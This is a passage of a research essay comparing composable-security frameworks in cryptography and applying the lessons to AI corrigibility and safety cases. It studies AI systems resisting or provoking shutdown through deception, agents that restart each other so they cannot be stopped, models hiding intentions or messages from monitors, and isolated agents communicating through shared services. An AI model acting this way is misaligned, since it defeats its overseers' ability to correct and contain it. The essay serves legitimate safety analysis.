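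Douglas Wikström also found concrete protocols difficult to describe and analyse in full UC because of its generality and complexity. He had already introduced a simplified version in his 2005 thesis, and he published an updated account, *Simplified Universal Composability Framework*, in 2016. His framework fixes the parties and all subprotocols at the start, and the adversary chooses whom to corrupt before the run. He considers it straightforward to extend the framework to adversaries who choose during the run.

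Machines in this framework form a graph, and a link between two of them works like a pair of shared tapes. Since the graph never changes, messages need no session identifiers. A separate machine, the *communication model*, determines what the adversary can do to messages in transit. In a model of the Internet, the adversary can insert, delay or remove them. To switch from the real system to the ideal one, a designer only changes which machines are linked, and the composition theorem becomes, in Wikström's words, "almost trivial". The fixed graph is close to the fixed networks of reactive simulatability, and neither allows machines to be added during a run.

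Wikström observes that there are now so many frameworks that it is nearly impossible to understand each well enough to compare them validly. To make his own easier to relate to others, he gives reversible transformations that turn any protocol with several ideal functionalities into a protocol with at most one, so that only this simple case has to be compared. He did not make this comparison with constructive cryptography, although he considers it one of the two frameworks closest to his own in spirit and was corresponding with its designers.

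### Constructive cryptography and UC

Maurer and Renner likewise left a detailed comparison with earlier frameworks to future papers. If Rausch and colleagues were right that they gave the first embedding between complete frameworks, no full translation between UC and constructive cryptography existed before 2022.

The two definitions can still be compared directly. In the setting with Alice, Bob and Eve, constructive cryptography requires one simulator σ that works for every distinguisher. Strong simulatability has the same order of quantifiers, with the environment in place of the distinguisher. A proof like the one for the one-time pad therefore needs the same simulator in both frameworks.

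Beyond such cases, several differences complicate translation between UC and constructive cryptography. A UC functionality that lets the adversary block all messages does not guarantee constructive cryptography's first condition, that the protocol works when nobody attacks. With several dishonest parties, a UC proof with a joint simulator may not give a construction with separate simulators. In the other direction, a joint simulator can always run separate ones side by side, but the result would still need UC's identities and running-time rules. Interval-wise guarantees are harder to translate because they are deliberately weaker than UC's definition.

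### Why no framework has won

Rausch and colleagues call UC the most widely used framework for universal composability, but they give no count to support this. Citation counts are a poor substitute. Bar-Ilan University's record for *A simpler variant of universally composable security for standard multiparty computation* lists 62 Scopus citations, which shows that researchers know about SUC, but some may have cited it only as related work. A useful count would record which definitions each proof relies on, which would be difficult because many papers leave part of the framework implicit.

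One unstated step concerns the independence of sessions. UC protocols are generally written for a single session. To reuse one, you have to add a wrapper that keeps the subroutines of different sessions apart, then argue that the security proof still holds. According to Rausch and colleagues, the UC literature relies on this argument throughout without stating it. Hofheinz and Shoup similarly observed that many UC05 protocols needed padding but omitted it. These are judgements by experts who read many such papers, and neither group measured how often the omissions occur.

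The best-documented reason for having several frameworks is that their designers had different aims. For example, some wanted a link to proof tools, while others wanted definitions that do not depend on a fixed machine model. No framework serves all these aims equally well, because a rule that simplifies the proof for one protocol often excludes another protocol.

This explains why new frameworks appeared, but not why UC kept its lead. The IITM model can express every UC protocol and many others, so cryptographers would have moved to it if they cared only about expressiveness. Rausch and colleagues report that cryptographers often choose a framework because they need a particular feature, prefer its syntax or already know it. Hofheinz and Shoup describe one of the main differences between GNUC and UC as a matter of taste. Both statements come from framework designers, and nobody in this literature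 seems to have asked the users.

Compatibility with earlier results probably affects the choice of framework more than taste does. A designer who works in UC can cite its many published functionalities and protocols directly, whereas in another framework she first has to show that they carry over. Hofheinz and Shoup built GNUC so that existing results would need few changes, and Rausch and colleagues present access to UC's results as the main practical benefit of their translation. This extra work may have kept users with UC, though that is an inference that later evidence could test. The translation removed much of the work of moving to the IITM model, so more UC users should have moved after 2022 if compatibility was the main obstacle.

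The flaws in UC gave its users little reason to switch to another framework. Wikström acknowledges that the original framework "was flawed in several ways", but holds that its core ideas are correct and that the parts needed for practical protocols have no flaws. Hofheinz and Shoup reached much the same conclusion about existing proofs, and even the strongest critics expect most results to remain valid in a corrected model. It is again an inference that this kept people from switching, but it fits the history, since each counterexample led to a new version of UC or a proposed repair, and none led to an attack on a deployed protocol.

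The habit of leaving details out of papers may also have helped. If a paper describes a functionality, a protocol and a simulator in a page or two of prose, most of its argument uses only what the frameworks have in common. The writers can name UC because readers know it, without relying on the rules that differ between frameworks. The choice of framework then matters little until someone tries to compose the protocol with another, or to check the proof by machine, as Lochbihler and Sefidgar did for a simple construction.

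## What alignment research can learn from the lack of a single framework

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Like composable security, it has several formalisms for the same idea, and researchers seldom prove how a result in one relates to a result in another. The cryptographic record suggests four lessons:

- State resource limits and interfaces exactly.
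- Publish counterexamples to definitions.
- Prove translations instead of demanding one winner.
- Expect useful results before the foundations are settled.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues for something close to the first. The other three are inferences from the history of the cryptographic frameworks.

*Corrigibility*, an AI system's acceptance of correction, including shutdown, is a good test case. Researchers have formalized it repeatedly since 2015 and usually measure new proposals against the same list of requirements.

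### Three models of a shutdown button

The list comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They start from the problem that an agent maximizing almost any *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes, scores higher if it keeps running, and so has a reason to resist shutdown. They look for a utility function U that meets five conditions:

1. U rewards shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button.
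2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. U rewards building subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N, the programmers' possibly flawed attempt to state their goals.

In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious U equals U_N if nobody presses the button, and otherwise pays a fixed reward c for shutting down. Suppose the agent's normal action is worth 10 if nobody presses, and the chance of a press is 50%. By deceiving the programmers, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, and either deception reduces the 10 to 9. Its expected scores are then:

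| Reward c | Act normally | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent prevents the press if the reward is low and provokes it if the reward is high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. Setting c to the highest value U_N can reach, here 10, removes both incentives in this simple model, but Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five conditions.

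Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, while shutdown is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because a human who knows her own preferences will switch the robot off if the action is bad for her.

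The robot's deference depends on its uncertainty. If it were sure that the action was worth 2, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would do better to bypass the human if she might block the action by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

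Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about the utility function as a general solution. In their example, an agent must maximize people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The programmers made their mistake in the rule for learning what people want, and the agent's uncertainty does not cover that rule.

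*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines the two approaches by putting the five conditions into an off-switch game. It adapts the game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the assistant observe different things, and giving the human more information can make the assistant less likely to wait.

Nayebi's assistant waits even when it is certain. It maximizes a weighted sum of five scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in that order. Acting without approval lowers the first score from +1 to −1, and one of his conditions on the weights amounts to

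> 2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

where B is the largest possible task score. The loss therefore exceeds anything the assistant could gain through lies, irreversible effects and the task together. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for this assistant is to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch usable.

### What a translation theorem would have to state

As with UC and the IITM model, a translation has to start from a list of differences. For corrigibility the list is shorter, but the differences go deeper:

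| | Soares and colleagues | Off-switch game | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| How shutdown happens | The agent observes the press and chooses to shut down | The human switches off a robot that waits | The human switches off an assistant that waits |
| Reason to accept it | U rewards shutdown as much as continuing | Uncertainty about what the human wants | A large weight on waiting |
| Subagents | Must obey shutdown commands | Not in the model | Inherit the five scores in the multi-round game |

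A theorem that carried Nayebi's result back to the original model might have this form:

> If a policy meets Nayebi's criteria in every game of a class G, with failure probability at most ε, then its translation meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 in every three-step model whose button presses come from a human in G, with failure probability at most f(ε).

Anyone proving such a theorem would first have to define obedience. In the off-switch game, the switch always works once the robot has waited, whereas the agent in the 2015 model can see that the button has been pressed and ignore it. The translation therefore needs either an extra step in which the assistant could disobey or an explicit assumption that it cannot. Otherwise, condition 1 holds only because of how the game defines the switch.

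The theorem would also have to be about either behaviour or incentives. Nayebi proves results about what the assistant does, while Soares and colleagues restrict what U rewards. They object to penalties for deception because the agent would still look for ways to influence its programmers that don't count as deception under the definition. They do not want a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Nayebi's weights override the incentive to skip approval but don't remove it, so a theorem about behaviour might hold where one about incentives fails.

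The simplest translation is false for the original off-switch game, because a robot that waits when it is unsure may bypass the human after it learns more. The theorem would need a condition that holds for every belief the robot can reach, much as a composition theorem needs one that holds for every environment.

Researchers also disagree about which conditions to keep. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests. Suppose an agent discovers that its own plan would cause a catastrophe and urges its operators to shut it down. The 2026 definition permits an incentive to do this, which the 2015 list counts as a fault. For the conditions they share, the stricter definition could still be translated into the looser one, but the two cannot be equivalent.

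Without a translation, researchers usually check a proposal against the 2015 list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, claims that its method meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, but the method needs an extension to meet condition 4. A common list is useful, but two proposals can both satisfy it under different interpretations of its conditions. Nayebi, for instance, supports condition 3 partly through truthfulness, arguing that an honest assistant cannot use false reasons to persuade people to press the button. An agent that used only true statements to get people to press it would still pass that part of the test.

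### Does corrigibility pass to subsystems?

Soares and colleagues want programmers to keep the ability to shut a system down even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Condition 4 expresses this as a restriction on what an agent builds. It requires the parts to be corrigible, but it is not a composition theorem because it does not establish that corrigible parts make a corrigible whole.

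Suppose two agents keep a web service running. Each shuts down when someone presses its button, and neither interferes with its own button. Each also restarts any part of the service that has stopped, including the other agent. Neither agent created the other, and a restarted agent still shuts down when its button is pressed, so both can satisfy all five conditions as written. But an operator who presses one button at a time cannot stop the pair.

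Nayebi's multi-round definition might exclude this case. It includes a meter for loss of human control, which each action raises by an amount the designer sets, and it forbids actions that raise the meter more than doing nothing would. The definition therefore forbids restarting another agent if the designer has assigned a risk to that action, but it may not if the designer overlooked it.

Nayebi makes the "spawn" action copy the five scores into any agent that an assistant creates. An attacker could overwrite the copy, so he also asks whether an inspector could check an arbitrary agent. No program can do this for every agent over unlimited time. Given any program P, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if P halts, so a perfect inspector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any general guarantee about subsystems therefore has to restrict how they are created,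 as GNUC does by requiring each machine to declare its subroutines in advance.

### Several safeguards in one safety argument

Developers of AI systems face a composition problem when they combine several safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This documentation would ideally be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

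According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Suppose a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent, stops 99% of escape attempts and a monitor, tested separately, also catches 99%. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But an agent skilled enough to find a gap in the sandbox may also be good at hiding its intentions from the monitor. Separate tests of the two safeguards can't rule out a combined failure rate as high as one in 100.

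The composition theorems do not solve this problem directly. They cover systems in which every component has to work, and they add up the components' errors. A backup safeguard has to work after another has failed, so the safety case needs the monitor's failure rate among attempts that escape the sandbox. A guarantee that held in every environment, including one with a broken sandbox, would provide that rate and justify multiplying it by the sandbox's failure rate.

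Safeguards can also affect each other through something they share. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because the model might otherwise learn to evade monitors that read it. Alignment training and monitoring both depend on that reasoning, much as many sessions of a protocol can depend on one signing key. Each safeguard might pass its own test even if training makes the monitor less effective.

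The assumption that components are separate had already failed that summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry in which the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the incident as a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now judges at each stage whether all the protections together are sufficient, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should be isolated from. Testing the whole system this way can reveal dependencies that separate tests miss, but the result covers only the attacks those models found, and OpenAI has to repeat the test when a stronger model arrives.

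### Exact limits and published counterexamples

In cryptography, whether central theorems were true depended on details of running time. Nayebi's multi-round theorem shows why such details also matter for corrigibility. It bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, and its assumptions are precise enough to check.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the weight that the assistant gives to the next round relative to the current one, and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, which is smaller than M/4 because it is the smallest of the first four weights. Therefore 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, so γ must be below 1/9. Designers of reinforcement learning systems commonly use values near 1. The design may work well for agents with γ of 1/9 or more,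 but this theorem does not cover them. Over ten rounds, the bound also multiplies the assistant's error by more than 9⁹, or about 387 million.

It also matters how that error is measured. Nayebi's abstract describes scores learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but his theorems require the error to be small for every possible history. A learned score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a few unusual situations, and an agent that maximizes the score has a reason to seek those situations out. The same question applies to OpenAI's recommendation of live monitoring with high recall, meaning that the monitor catches most misaligned actions. A safety case would have to specify what fraction it catches and how capable the monitored agent is.

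Counterexamples are useful for the same reason as in cryptography, where the forwarder and the flipper showed which information a simulator lacked. Nayebi claims that an inspector can check any agent over a limited number of steps in randomized polynomial time. His definition counts an agent as safe only if its probability of misbehaving is exactly zero, which seems too strict for this claim. An agent could draw a random candidate solution to a puzzle and misbehave if and only if the candidate is correct. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The inspector could therefore quickly determine whether a solution exists for any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and most complexity theorists believe this is impossible.

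The IITM definition of running time ignores events of negligible probability, which suggests a repair. If an inspector only has to detect agents that misbehave in at least one run in 1,000, about 4,600 independent runs without misbehaviour are enough to rule one out with 99% confidence. This assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Soares and colleagues did something similar when they published proofs that their first attempts failed. The example of two agents that restart each other could serve the same purpose for condition 4. Such examples show which assumption a definition leaves out, but they don't show that a deployed system is dangerous.

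### Is it a cost to have many formalisms?

Villa and colleagues think systems that control what AI agents may do are difficult to compare without a common formal foundation. Progent and Conseca, for example, both regulate agents through policies, but Progent lets a user's prompts change the agent's permissions, while Conseca divides the work between two agents.

They propose one in the style of cryptographic security games. An AI system consists of a learning phase and an inference phase. A predicate φ determines whether an answer is acceptable, given the prompt and its context. A system is *p-complete* if it gives acceptable answers with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. It is secure if an attacker with specified powers, such as changing training data or seeing the model, can raise the failure rate only slightly above 1 − p.

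Their composition theorem covers a system in which one model proposes answers and another filters them. If the first meets a requirement φ₂ and the second correctly judges a requirement φ₁, the combination should meet both. When the filter rejects a proposal, the system returns an empty answer, so the result depends on whether an empty answer counts as meeting the requirements. If the first model gave only helpful but insulting answers, a perfect filter would reject them all, and the combination would never help anyone. Constructive cryptography has a separate condition for runs without an attacker because of a similar problem.

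A common notation also makes it easier to see where a negative result applies. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptographic hardness to prove that efficient filters cannot always recognize harmful output. In Villa and colleagues' restatement of the proof, a malicious model hides messages in its answers, and only the judge of harmfulness can read them. They point out that such a model violates their completeness requirement, so the impossibility result does not apply to their setting without further argument. This would have been hard to see from the two papers' original definitions.

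The example supports the complaint about incomparable proposals, but it does not mean everyone has to adopt the same framework. Villa and colleagues made the comparison by translating someone else's theorem into their own terms, as Rausch and colleagues did with UC. Translation also takes work, because it has to be done for each pair of formalisms unless one of them is general enough to contain the others. For corrigibility, a first step would be to prove which of the five conditions still hold when moved from one model to another.

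### When nobody can write the ideal specification

Cryptographers disagree about how to model machines, but they agree on the form of a security definition and can usually write down the ideal functionality, which takes a few lines for a secure channel. Alignment researchers often have neither an agreed form nor a specification, and this is the strongest objection to drawing lessons from cryptography. A theorem that translates results between frameworks has little value if nobody knows whether the property it preserves is the one that matters.

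The alignment papers support the objection. Soares and colleagues write that they are not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails, and that their assumption of a utility function for safe shutdown is unrealistic. Villa and colleagues assume that φ exists, although they hold that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system. Nayebi leaves the developer to learn accurate scores for truthfulness and the rest. He describes this as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but it also moves much of the specification into the training data. A reader can inspect an ideal functionality line by line and notice that it leaks too much, but a learned score has no such text to inspect.

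The fourth lesson carries over least well to AI. Cryptographers could keep using UC while they repaired it, because its known flaws led to no attack on a deployed protocol. That record gives little reassurance about AI safeguards, because an assumption of isolation has already failed there in practice. Partial methods can still be worth using in the meantime. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but considers it far better than current practice if the company fully implements it. This is a reason to adopt the guidelines early, but not to treat a completed safety case as proof.

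The objection is weaker for safeguards with a definite task. An ideal sandbox could be a machine that gives an agent its assignment, accepts one answer of limited length, and passes nothing else in or out. To compare a real sandbox with it, a developer would have to list every service that agents in different sandboxes can reach. OpenAI's guidelines mention one such service, an internet cache, and recommend attacking it in tests. If one agent can store a file there and another can read it, an environment that controls both agents can distinguish the real system from the ideal one. The developer must then remove the shared cache or include it in the specification, in which case the rest of the safety case cannot assume that the agents are isolated.
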